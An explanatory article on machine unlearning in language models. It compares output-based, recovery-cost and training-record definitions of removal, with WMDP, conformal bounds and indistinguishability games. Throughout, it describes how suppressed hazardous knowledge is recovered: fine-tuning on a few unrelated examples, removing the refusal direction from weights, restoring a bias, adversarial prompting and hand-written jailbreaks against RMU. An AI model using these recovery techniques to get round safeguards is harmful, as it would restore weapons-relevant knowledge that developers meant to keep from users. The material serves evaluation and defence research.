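# Defining the removal of knowledge from AI models: outputs, recovery cost and training records

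## What it could mean for a model to have lost knowledge

Machine unlearning is research on making a trained model lose something it has learned. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and privacy motivated most of the early work. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Safety later became another motive, because developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, want those models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

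Either way, the developer claims that the model no longer holds the *target knowledge*, meaning the facts or skills the developer wants gone. This is harder to check than the deletion of a file, because a language model does not store facts as separate records.

### Weights, training and probabilities

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. It takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the function again. Researchers write P_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to answer y after prompt x.

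A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. The full process runs through hundreds of billions of tokens or more. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a trained model, using a much smaller, hand-picked set of texts. Each document leaves a small change spread across weights that also serve everything else the model does, so the weights contain no separate entry on a particular virus that someone could delete.

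A model's probabilities carry more information than its answers. If a model picks a wrong option on a four-choice question, its answer looks the same whether it gave the right option a probability of 0.26, just below that of the option it picked, or 0.001.

### Keeping knowledge out and taking it out

*Filtering* means leaving material that teaches the target knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology relevant to weapons. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained two or more of them. Their strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the main training set's documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could readmit the harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion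 weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, using the same architecture and 550 billion training tokens for each.

A developer who discovers unwanted material in the training data only after training can discard the model and train a new one without it. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) class this as exact unlearning in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods. Because retraining is expensive, other methods alter the existing model instead, which is what *unlearning* usually means in practice. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the unwanted text so that the model is less likely to produce it. Other methods disrupt the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer, whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

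The usual standard for judging whether a model has lost knowledge is the *never-trained reference*, a model trained in the same way but without the material that teaches the target knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning for language models, defines the task using the output probabilities of three models: the original, the reference and the unlearned model. The method should bring the unlearned model's probabilities as close as possible to the reference's. Formal definitions differ mainly in how they measure closeness.

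The reference model may still answer some questions on the subject correctly, because it can work them out from related material. It can also be harmful in some settings. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer, the models did well.

### Models A, B and C

Three models make the question concrete. They share a design and perform alike on every other subject.

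- **Model A** never saw the material that teaches the target knowledge.
- **Model B** saw it, and the developer truly removed what the model had learned from it.
- **Model C** saw it, and the developer only stopped the knowledge from showing. Its weights still hold it. This is *suppression*.

The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are of type A, and their unfiltered counterpart is the kind of model a developer would start from to make a B. Models of type C also exist. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied models from which RMU, a leading unlearning method, had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of it. Ten examples on another subject cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

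It is doubtful whether anyone has yet built a Model B. Ren and colleagues point to a growing body of findings that methods designed to remove knowledge may in effect only suppress it. The answer also depends partly on what "truly removed" means, which researchers disagree about.

### Four levels of access

What an outsider can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. The same four levels of access apply to an auditor checking whether the knowledge is gone and an attacker trying to recover it.

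| Access | What its holder can do | What that makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Send prompts and read the replies | Direct questions, rephrasings, prompts crafted to get around refusals |
| Answer probabilities | Also read how probable the model finds each candidate answer | Detecting a preference for the right answer that never surfaces in a reply |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Submit texts on which the developer's servers train a copy of the model | Attempts to bring the knowledge back, within limits the developer sets |
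| Full weights | Run, inspect and alter the model without supervision | Reading activations, editing weights, fine-tuning of any kind |

Auditors call the lowest level of access to a model black-box and the highest white-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class access to probabilities and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, between the two. They report that outside evaluators of leading models often get only black-box access, sometimes for less than a week.

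OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. An auditor who wants to fine-tune a current OpenAI model will have to negotiate for access.

The auditor cannot learn how the model was made from any of the four levels. That requires the *training record*, which is evidence of the data and steps that produced the model. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to such material "outside-the-box", and Charnock and colleagues grade it separately from access to the model. At their lowest grade, the developer names the topics it excluded. At a higher grade, it estimates how much sensitive text its filters missed, and at the highest, it lets the evaluator run controlled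 searches of the dataset.

### WMDP, probes and relearning attacks

Much of the research on hazardous knowledge relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It is a set of 4,157 four-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The researchers could not publish truly dangerous information, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background knowledge for misuse, while a high score shows that it has this knowledge, though perhaps not the ability to make a weapon with it. To check that scores on the proxy reflect dangerous knowledge, the researchers held back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before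 and after unlearning.

The tester takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's choice, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method, CUT, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent. But a model can score above 25 percent without knowing any biology, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. They therefore built a subset of 868 questions, leaving out any that three other models could guess from the options alone, and another of 1,076 in which the model never sees the options side by side. A score far below 25 percent would also be suspicious, because a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if something in it distinguishes that answer from the others.

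WMDP in this form is an *output test*, which uses only a model's answers or their probabilities. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's activations using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract information from them. Li and colleagues trained a probe to pick the right option from the activations of a model after CUT, using half of the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity, and tested it on the other half. It did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and they concluded that CUT had not merely masked the knowledge. But the probe was linear, so it could find only information encoded in a simple way, and the knowledge could still have been there in a more complex form.

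In a *relearning attack*, the attacker fine-tunes the model on target or related material and measures how quickly the target knowledge returns. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a typical example using three open models of roughly four to eight billion weights. After unlearning, each model was trained for 100 steps on 100 samples from the WMDP biology domain. Models treated with existing unlearning methods quickly regained their scores, while the paper's own method, LOCUS, slowed the return.

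Such a result is harder to interpret than the one from Łucki and colleagues, because the attacker's texts are about the target subject and some of the gain may be new learning. Experimenters can distinguish new learning from recovered knowledge by testing the model on *held-out facts*, which are target facts that the attacker neither supplies nor could guess. If the model can state these facts after the attack, they came from its weights.

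### Removing data and removing knowledge

A patient may want the influence of one medical record removed from a model, while a biosecurity official wants a technique removed, whichever documents the model learned it from. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for both aims and have often chosen the wrong tests as a result. They propose *untraining* for removing the influence of particular examples, and keep *unlearning* for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

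Each aim has its own never-trained reference. Let D be the full training set, S the *forget set* (the examples handed over for removal) and S_full every example in D that carries the concept. Then

- untraining aims at the model that training on D without S would have produced;
- unlearning aims at the model that training on D without S_full would have produced.

Untraining and unlearning have the same result when the forget set contains every example of the concept. Otherwise their results can differ greatly, as the paper illustrates with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star, while the rest of the data contains several more circles and few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learns what a circle is from the remaining circles, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it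 fails on all circles and all stars.

How much untraining changes depends on how far the model memorised the examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score that Feldman proposed in 2020. For an example x it is

Pr[correct on x, after training on D] − Pr[correct on x, after training on D without x],

with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training. A photograph of a cat that someone mislabelled "chair" scores high, since no model would call it a chair without having seen that very example. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero. If every example in the forget set is like that and has little effect on other predictions, perfect untraining leaves the model exactly as it was.

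The distinction determines which tests are relevant to an auditor. A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, so it suits untraining. But a model can pass it for every document in a forget set on virology and still know the virology from other documents. For hazardous knowledge, the right reference is therefore the one without S_full, which model A represents.

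In practice, nobody can list S_full with certainty. O'Brien and colleagues approximated it with keywords and deliberately removed too much. The idea does not work for very general skills. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model may learn from almost anything, and they exclude such cases from their definition.

In *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for even stricter usage. They would reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data, and they want developers who only control outputs to say so. In their example, a model has learned general mathematics from a set of worked problems. If those problems are blocked from its output, it can still solve new ones, but a model retrained without them would lack that ability.

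### Three rival answers

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that whether a model has lost knowledge depends on its outputs. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data and carries a statistical guarantee against revealing it than one that never trained on the data and might reveal it anyway. By this standard, a sufficiently well-made model C is a success.

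*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a standard based on *recovery cost*, under which restoring a removed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Models A and B meet that standard, but model C does not.

On a third view, whether a model has lost knowledge depends on its training record. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe that different datasets can yield the same model. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it used a particular procedure, which outsiders can examine. The strictest version of this view requires proof that the material was never used, so only model A qualifies, and model B fails however thorough the removal was.

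The choice among these answers may matter little from day to day for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can screen replies, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Developers can do none of this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. By the end of 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Every user of an open-weight model has the fourth level of access. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of such a model therefore has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model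 later but cannot close an open one. A developer who publishes a model C believing it is a B therefore cannot recall the copies after finding the mistake.

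## The view that outputs decide

A chatbot can do harm through its outputs, for instance by revealing a patient's diagnosis or explaining a technique to a poisoner. For this reason, Alkhatib and colleagues judge removal by outputs. They argue that developers use modern networks as systems that turn inputs into outputs, and that the numbers inside are mostly uninterpretable and of little use for judging the risk to users. They want a developer to be able to certify, for example, that a deployed system emits a user's private information at most 1 percent of the time.

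Most unlearning research aims instead to bring a model close to a reference model that was never trained on the data. Alkhatib and colleagues object that similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour, and that the reference can also behave in unwanted ways. They add that a developer can forge the record showing that a model was never trained on some data.

### Problems with copying the reference

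Suppose a model computes a · b · x from an input x, with weights a and b. If a is 1,000 and x is 1, changing b by 0.01 moves the output by 10. Alkhatib and colleagues tested whether real networks can be this sensitive by flipping the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which changed each network's weights by at most 2 percent overall. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points in the least affected network and by 82 in the most affected one, whose top prediction changed on 99 percent of the test images. The experiment shows that a small distance between weights doesn't guarantee that an unlearned model will behave well, though unlearned models may not usually misbehave, since unlearning methods don't flip signs at random.

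The objection to the reference is more troubling because most formal definitions rely on it. CommonCanvas-XL-C is an image generator whose developers trained its image-producing network only on Creative Commons photographs. Given the prompt "SpongeBob SquarePants", it still drew a recognisable SpongeBob, and it did the same for Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader. If a rights holder complained, the developers would have no copyrighted images to remove.

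Alkhatib and colleagues think it plausible that some of the photographs contained features of the characters. In that case, the generator could still learn the concept from its training data, so it is a reference for a model trained without certain images, not for a model without SpongeBob. A generator trained without those photographs too might not draw him, but to build one, a developer would have to find every such photograph.

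Retraining can also change a model's first answer while keeping the right one among its plausible answers. In an ImageNet experiment by Alkhatib and colleagues, retraining without a forget set cut accuracy on the forgotten images from 84 to 33 percent. Each model also produced a set of plausible labels for every image, meant to include the right one 95 percent of the time. The share of forgotten images whose set lacked the right label rose only from 6 to 8 percent.

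Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, found a similar effect in medical prediction. They retrained a heart-disease model without the patients' smoking status. Smoking no longer appeared to matter under two standard methods for measuring a feature's influence, yet it still affected the predictions through blood pressure and body mass index.

### A bound on how often a bad reply occurs

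In place of a reference model, Alkhatib and colleagues put two rates. A developer chooses a grading function, which scores each output, and a threshold above which an output is admissible. An unlearned model meets their (α, β) standard if

- on the material it should retain, its outputs are admissible with probability at least 1 − α;
- on the material it should forget, its outputs are inadmissible with probability at least β.

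If outputs are graded on correctness, for example, the model has to be right about the retained material and fail on the forgotten material. The developer may achieve this by retraining, editing weights or screening replies. Anyone with labelled test data for both kinds of material can check how often the model is correct on each.

To certify such rates from a finite sample, they use learn-then-test, a general framework for controlling any risk that a developer chooses to measure. They work out the special case of *conformal prediction*, which bounds how often a new case will score above a cutoff, whatever the model's inner workings. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets the cutoff at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, where n is the number of scored examples, α is the tolerated error rate and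 the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 999 prompts typical of its users and scores each reply for how much private information it reveals, with higher scores for worse leaks. For an error rate of 1 percent, the cutoff is at position

(999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.

The auditor sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as the cutoff. If the next user's prompt comes from the same source as the 999 prompts, its reply's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The top ten places lie above the cutoff, so the chance of a worse reply is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent.

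But the sample determines the cutoff, and a reply just below it might still reveal too much. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this problem by fixing the acceptable score in advance and calibrating the number of attempts. Their system does not change the model's weights. The model drafts a reply, and a second language model, the verifier, grades how well it avoids a forbidden subject, such as Taylor Swift. If the grade is too low, the first model receives the verifier's feedback and tries again.

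For each calibration prompt, the developer counts how many attempts the model takes to produce an acceptable reply. With 999 prompts, the 990th smallest count becomes the limit, and a new prompt then gets an acceptable reply within that limit at least 99 percent of the time. If no reply within the limit is acceptable, the system returns the best of the rejected replies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that the quality of forgetting improved by about 58 percent on average over earlier methods.

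If the verifier misjudges a share ε of replies, the guaranteed rate falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε. For example, a verifier that errs 2 percent of the time lowers a guaranteed rate of 99 percent to 97 percent. The developer can compensate by allowing more attempts, but only if the verifier's error rate is below the developer's target error rate.

Conformal guarantees are also averages over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a predictor that satisfies a 90 percent guarantee by always working for 90 percent of people and never for the other 10 percent. Likewise, if 1 prompt in 100 concerns the removed subject, a chatbot could reveal everything on each of those prompts and still meet a 99 percent bound. Testing the forgotten material separately, as the (α, β) standard requires, prevents this. But a model could still pass the separate test if nearly all its failures concerned one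 laboratory protocol within the subject. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that, in general, no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input.

The 1 percent is an average over calibration samples too. For any one sample, the true rate of acceptable replies is a draw from a beta distribution, here Beta(990, 10). The true rate of bad replies would be above 1 percent in nearly half of all audits, and above 1.6 percent in about one in twenty. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail determines how often an auditor draws an unlucky sample. Using more calibration prompts makes the distribution narrower.

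### Certified removal compares weights

The formal standard that Alkhatib and colleagues want to replace is the one that Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set out. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce many different models, so the definition compares two distributions over models. Let A be the training algorithm, D the data, x the example to remove and M the removal method. The method achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset, every x and every set T of possible models,

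P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. T could be, say, all models in which a particular weight is above 0.2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, such a set can be at most about 11 percent more likely after removal than after retraining, or the other way round.

Requiring the two distributions of weights to be close is stronger than requiring outputs to match. Whether a tester asks questions, trains a probe or fine-tunes the model, the test is a computation on the returned weights, and no such computation can make the two distributions easier to tell apart. A small ε and δ therefore limit every test that uses the returned model alone. But two models can give the same answers with very different weights, and a model that retains the knowledge can pass any finite set of output tests.

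For the same reason, Alkhatib and colleagues go too far when they say that even certified indistinguishability guarantees nothing about outputs. With small ε and δ, any given reply is about as likely from the unlearned model as from a retrained one. Their sign-flipping experiment is evidence against using plain distance between weights as the measure, which Guo and colleagues also reject, for a different reason. In Guo and colleagues' example, each training example has its own weight in a linear model, and that weight is exactly zero if the example was absent. If a removal method leaves a tiny non-zero value there, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was present. The objection to using the retrained model as the reference still holds, because certification guarantees only that outputs will be like that model's, including the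 bad ones.

Certificates are also hard to obtain. Guo and colleagues proved theirs for linear models. Their method corrects the weights in one step, and random noise added during the original training hides any remaining trace of the example. Most methods for large networks still have no certificate.

In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) proposed a weaker requirement that applies only to what a developer publishes. After each deletion request, their method updates a private model with a few training steps and publishes a copy with random noise added to its weights. The published copy must be indistinguishable from what the developer would have published after retraining, but the private model may keep traces of the deleted data. They call unlearning *perfect* if the private state also meets this standard. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains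 that this state includes all the parameters from the whole sequence of deletions.

The "output" in this scheme is still a set of weights, not a reply to a question, and the proofs cover only convex models, which are far simpler than language models. But the same division applies to a chatbot that users can only query, since its replies are published and its weights are private. Neel and colleagues remark that a secret state requires additional trust in the security of the training system. For a chatbot, that trust must also cover the security of the weights.

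### A game of telling two models apart

In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) define indistinguishability with the kind of game cryptographers use to define secure encryption.

1. An adversary chooses a dataset. A challenger trains a model on it and hands that model over.
2. The adversary picks the forget set.
3. The challenger makes two more models, one by unlearning and one by retraining without the forget set.
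4. The challenger presents the two in random order, and the adversary guesses which is which.

The adversary receives the weights of both candidates in the full-weights version, but can only send them inputs and read their outputs in the query-only version. An unlearning method passes if no efficient adversary can win with probability noticeably above one half. The query-only version is a demanding form of *behavioural indistinguishability*, where no output test in a stated class can distinguish the model from the never-trained reference. Here the class contains every efficient test, and the tester also has the original model.

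Brimhall and colleagues proved that a deterministic unlearning method cannot pass when training is random, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and check which candidate matches the result. This rules out several well-known methods, including the one by Guo and colleagues, which uses randomness only during training. A nearest-neighbour classifier does pass. It stores its training examples and looks up the closest ones, so deleting an example leaves exactly the classifier that retraining without it would produce.

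Another way to try to pass the query-only game is to add noise to the model's answers to achieve *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any one training example can affect a result. But the developer has to add so much noise that the model becomes useless. This is because the adversary may name the entire dataset as the forget set, and the answers then have to look like those of a model that trained on nothing. This finding assumes that the adversary can ask a very large number of questions, and it doesn't necessarily extend to noise added during training.

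Four existing methods failed the game when Brimhall and colleagues tested them on ResNet-18, an image classifier they trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. Over 128 trials with different forget sets, their adversary, which compared only outputs, picked the right model more than 60 percent of the time at every forget-set size, and every time when the forget set was a whole class. The three methods without a certificate usually lowered the score on a membership inference attack below the score for a model that had never seen the images. The outputs of unlearned models also tended to be closer to the original model's than those of retrained models were.

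The fourth method came with an (ε, δ) certificate. In a separate test with 1,000 forgotten images, the adversary still identified its models every time, using a decision rule matched to the method's noise level. The certificate limits what someone can learn from the returned model alone, whereas this adversary could compare that model with the original. Brimhall and colleagues also note that the usual choices of ε and δ are so loose that the unlearned models are noticeably closer to the original.

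Losing the game doesn't prove that a model retains the knowledge. A model that refuses every question about virology would lose, because the reference answers some of them. It could still meet the (α, β) standard for virology. An exact copy of the reference would win the game but could still produce the unwanted content. People who judge removal by outputs may therefore mean either that bad outputs must be rare or that all outputs must resemble the reference's.

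In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) propose a test that needs no reference model, since an auditor who has only the released model cannot check a comparison with one. They give the model inputs from either the retained data or a mixture of retained and forgotten data, and the model passes if its outputs don't reveal which source the inputs came from. They prove that a model that passes and also performs well on the retained data will behave much like a retrained one, provided that the retrained model's own outputs are similar for both sources. This condition suits the removal of one patient's record among thousands of similar ones, but it is a poor fit for the removal of a whole subject, because a reply about viruses usually reveals that the question was about viruses.

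### Where an output guarantee is enough

The output view works best for a fixed model that people can only send questions to. Mazhar and Galhotra argue that unlearning tests have to work under these conditions, because many models are available only as a service, and that the tests must be cheap enough to rerun with each release. For example, the developer of a hospital chatbot can sample ordinary users' questions, measure how often the replies reveal a deleted record, and recalibrate when the model or the questions change. If the rate stays low enough, it matters little to the patient whether the weights still contain her record. The acceptable rate depends on the harm, and for a weapon design a single complete answer may be too many. It also depends on volume, since a 1 percent rate at a million questions a day means 10,000 bad replies daily.

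The guarantee doesn't hold when someone chooses prompts to find leaks, because the counting argument requires the next prompt to come from the same source as the calibration prompts. Alkhatib and colleagues give an example from a version of Llama-2-7B that Microsoft released after trying to erase the Harry Potter novels from it. Their prompt described a magical sport on broomsticks without naming the series. The model answered "Quaffle", a ball in that sport, and attributed it to Terry Pratchett's Discworld books.

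An output guarantee also covers only the model the auditor tested. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can also run the model without its filters. The system of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues would then give no protection, because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

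### How its defenders reply

Alkhatib and colleagues accept that adversarial questioning is a "substantive" limitation, but they think developers can manage it with statistical methods designed for shifting data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues likewise found that their success rate stayed close to the promised one where the usual assumptions might not hold. Corrections for shifting data help when the developer can estimate how the questions have changed. But an attacker can search for prompts unlike any in the calibration sample, and the developer then can't use that sample to estimate the risk.

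Critics may also object that somebody has to define a bad output in advance, whereas indistinguishability seems to cover every harm. Alkhatib and colleagues reply that this generality is misleading, and that an explicit grading function at least makes clear which harm the guarantee covers. This clarity helps an auditor, but the guarantee does not cover a harm that nobody thought to grade.

Data-protection law poses a harder problem for this view because it mainly regulates how organisations process personal data, not what their models output. Someone with a right to stop a company from using her data may not care that she rarely appears in the model's outputs. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that output guarantees alone may not meet the legal standard. They propose output control for the behaviour of deployed systems and separate work on the weights to stop adversaries from reconstructing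 training data, and they consider both necessary. For an open-weight model, most of the protection must then come from the work on the weights.

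## The view that the cost of recovery decides

Once someone has a model's weights, the public's protection depends on how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, sets the standard that restoring a removed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. The researchers add that meeting this standard would be a strong defence against malicious fine-tuning.

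The standard requires only that an attacker who starts from the unlearned model has no advantage over one who starts from model A. It doesn't require recovery to be impossible, because no change to the weights can achieve that. An attacker with enough computing power can always train a model from scratch, as Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, and an attacker can also teach virology to A.

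Differences unrelated to the target knowledge don't count against a developer. A model that refuses every question about virology would fail a test of whether it can be told apart from the never-trained reference, but it meets the recovery standard if restoring its knowledge of virology takes as much work as teaching virology to the reference. The developer may also keep useful skills that the model learned from the removed data, as long as those skills don't make the target knowledge easier to relearn. Yoon and colleagues would not count keeping such skills as unlearning.

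### Recovery cost as a ratio

To measure recovery cost, an auditor has to choose an attack family F, a unit of cost, and a score τ that counts as recovery. For a model with weights θ, the recovery cost is

C(θ) = the smallest cost(a) among attacks a in F with score(a(θ)) ≥ τ,

where a(θ) is the model after the attack. The auditor estimates this cost for the unlearned model and for the never-trained reference, and divides one by the other:

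R = C(θ_unlearned) / C(θ_reference).

By Google DeepMind's standard, the knowledge is gone if R is close to 1.

Suppose the reference model needs 10,000 fine-tuning steps on virology papers to answer 60 percent of a set of questions, and the unlearned model needs 50. The ratio is 50 / 10,000 = 0.005. The attacker needs only half a percent of the steps it would take to teach the subject, which suggests that the developer has made a model C.

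The number 50 means little without the 10,000, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Target knowledge | Unlearned model | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 50 steps | 10,000 steps | 0.005 |
| Virology, with a defence that slows fine-tuning | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 0.2 |
| Twenty door codes | 50 steps | 55 steps | 0.91 |

Any model can memorise twenty short codes in about 50 steps, so quick relearning isn't evidence that the codes were still in the weights. In the middle case, the developer could truthfully announce that the model withstood more than a thousand steps of attack, although the attacker still saves four fifths of the work. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, so a given number of steps can't show whether the information was hidden or removed.

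The same applies to a result in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, where strong enough fine-tuning partly restored capabilities that the paper's method had suppressed. Enough fine-tuning on biology would also raise the reference's score, so partial recovery alone doesn't show that the method failed.

The ratio can also depend on the unit. If the unit is target documents, the recovery that Łucki and colleagues achieved with ten unrelated examples required none, whereas the never-trained reference would have needed many.

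The ratio can also exceed 1, if a defence makes the model harder to teach than an ordinary model that never saw the material. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes suppressing a capability at release from preventing a model from acquiring it later. In its experiments, models with suppressed outputs could still learn the forbidden material, so the paper proposes controlling which changes later fine-tuning can make. But with such a defence, the excess over 1 measures resistance to fine-tuning, which a developer might add to a model that still holds the knowledge.

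### Why the cheapest attack counts

A defence can work well against one attack and fail against another. Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, to refuse certain questions. They then edited its weights to delete the direction in its activations that carries refusal. This attack eliminated refusals in models given ordinary refusal training, but models trained to resist it still refused at least 89 percent of the time. However, eight steps of fine-tuning removed most refusals from every model of both kinds. For an attacker who could use either method, the special training therefore added at most eight steps to the work. This experiment concerned refusals, but the same reasoning applies to knowledge.

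Recovery may not require any training. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The experimenters trained the networks to stop reporting one feature while leaving the compression step unchanged. In one group, the networks detected the feature again when the experimenters restored a saved bias, a constant added to the network's output. An attacker would need to know or guess the old value, but an auditor who counted only fine-tuning steps would miss this kind of recovery.

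Recovery also depends on the form of the questions. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse questions about geography, and both refused all 159 test questions, such as the one asking for the capital of Canada. They then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the two models to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the models picked it 91 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the original model. This shows that the knowledge remained usable without any fine-tuning. The method would not have helped an attacker much, however, because the small model's own most frequent suggestions were right about as often over the full set of questions.

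Proud and Fram's own criterion sets a budget B for the attacker. The model's score must stay at or below τ after every attack within that budget, in every question format. This amounts to requiring a recovery cost above B. They also limit how much the unlearning may damage other skills, since a developer could otherwise pass by wrecking the model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report such damage in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, where some models lost accuracy on everything after repeated unlearning and further training couldn't restore it.

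No method that Proud and Fram tested met all their requirements. For instance, they tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl while preserving its Python and Bash. Editing a single layer achieved this in all five runs, but each model then regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples.

### Relearning speed and held-out facts

Relearning attacks and tests on held-out facts measure different things, though researchers often treat them as one experiment. A *relearning-speed test* measures how fast the knowledge returns, and a *held-out test* measures whether the weights still contain facts that the attacker didn't supply.

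Xu and colleagues tested how quickly Yi-6B, an open model with about six billion weights, relearned forgotten information. A version of gradient ascent with an added term to preserve the model's other behaviour lowered accuracy on the forget set from 79 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the settings. A single pass of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77 percent. They call such forgetting reversible and conclude that the methods had merely suppressed the information.

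A reference model never trained on the data would also have improved after the same pass, but by less, and the size of that difference is the evidence for suppression. Xu and colleagues also found that training on the forget set restored performance fastest, while training on related or unrelated texts restored it more slowly. Recovery from unrelated texts is the stronger evidence for suppression, as with the ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used.

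In a held-out test, the attacker can train for much longer. If the facts are independent, the never-trained reference model can score no better than chance on the held-out ones, however long the attacker trains it. The test therefore needs only a score clearly above chance, not a count of training steps.

### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger define removal by the information in the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

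I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. In their example, the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the training texts had said so, the weights after unlearning should not have been predictably different. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

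Supporters of this criterion argue that hidden information remains exposed to attacks that nobody has tried yet. If the weights contain no information about Y, no attack on them can reveal it. An auditor can't test every *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, and the failure of some is weak evidence that the rest will fail. RMU, for example, withstood many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones that people wrote by hand.

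Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They divide the facts at random into five groups of 157. The attacker receives four groups, called T, and the fifth, V, stays hidden.
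4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

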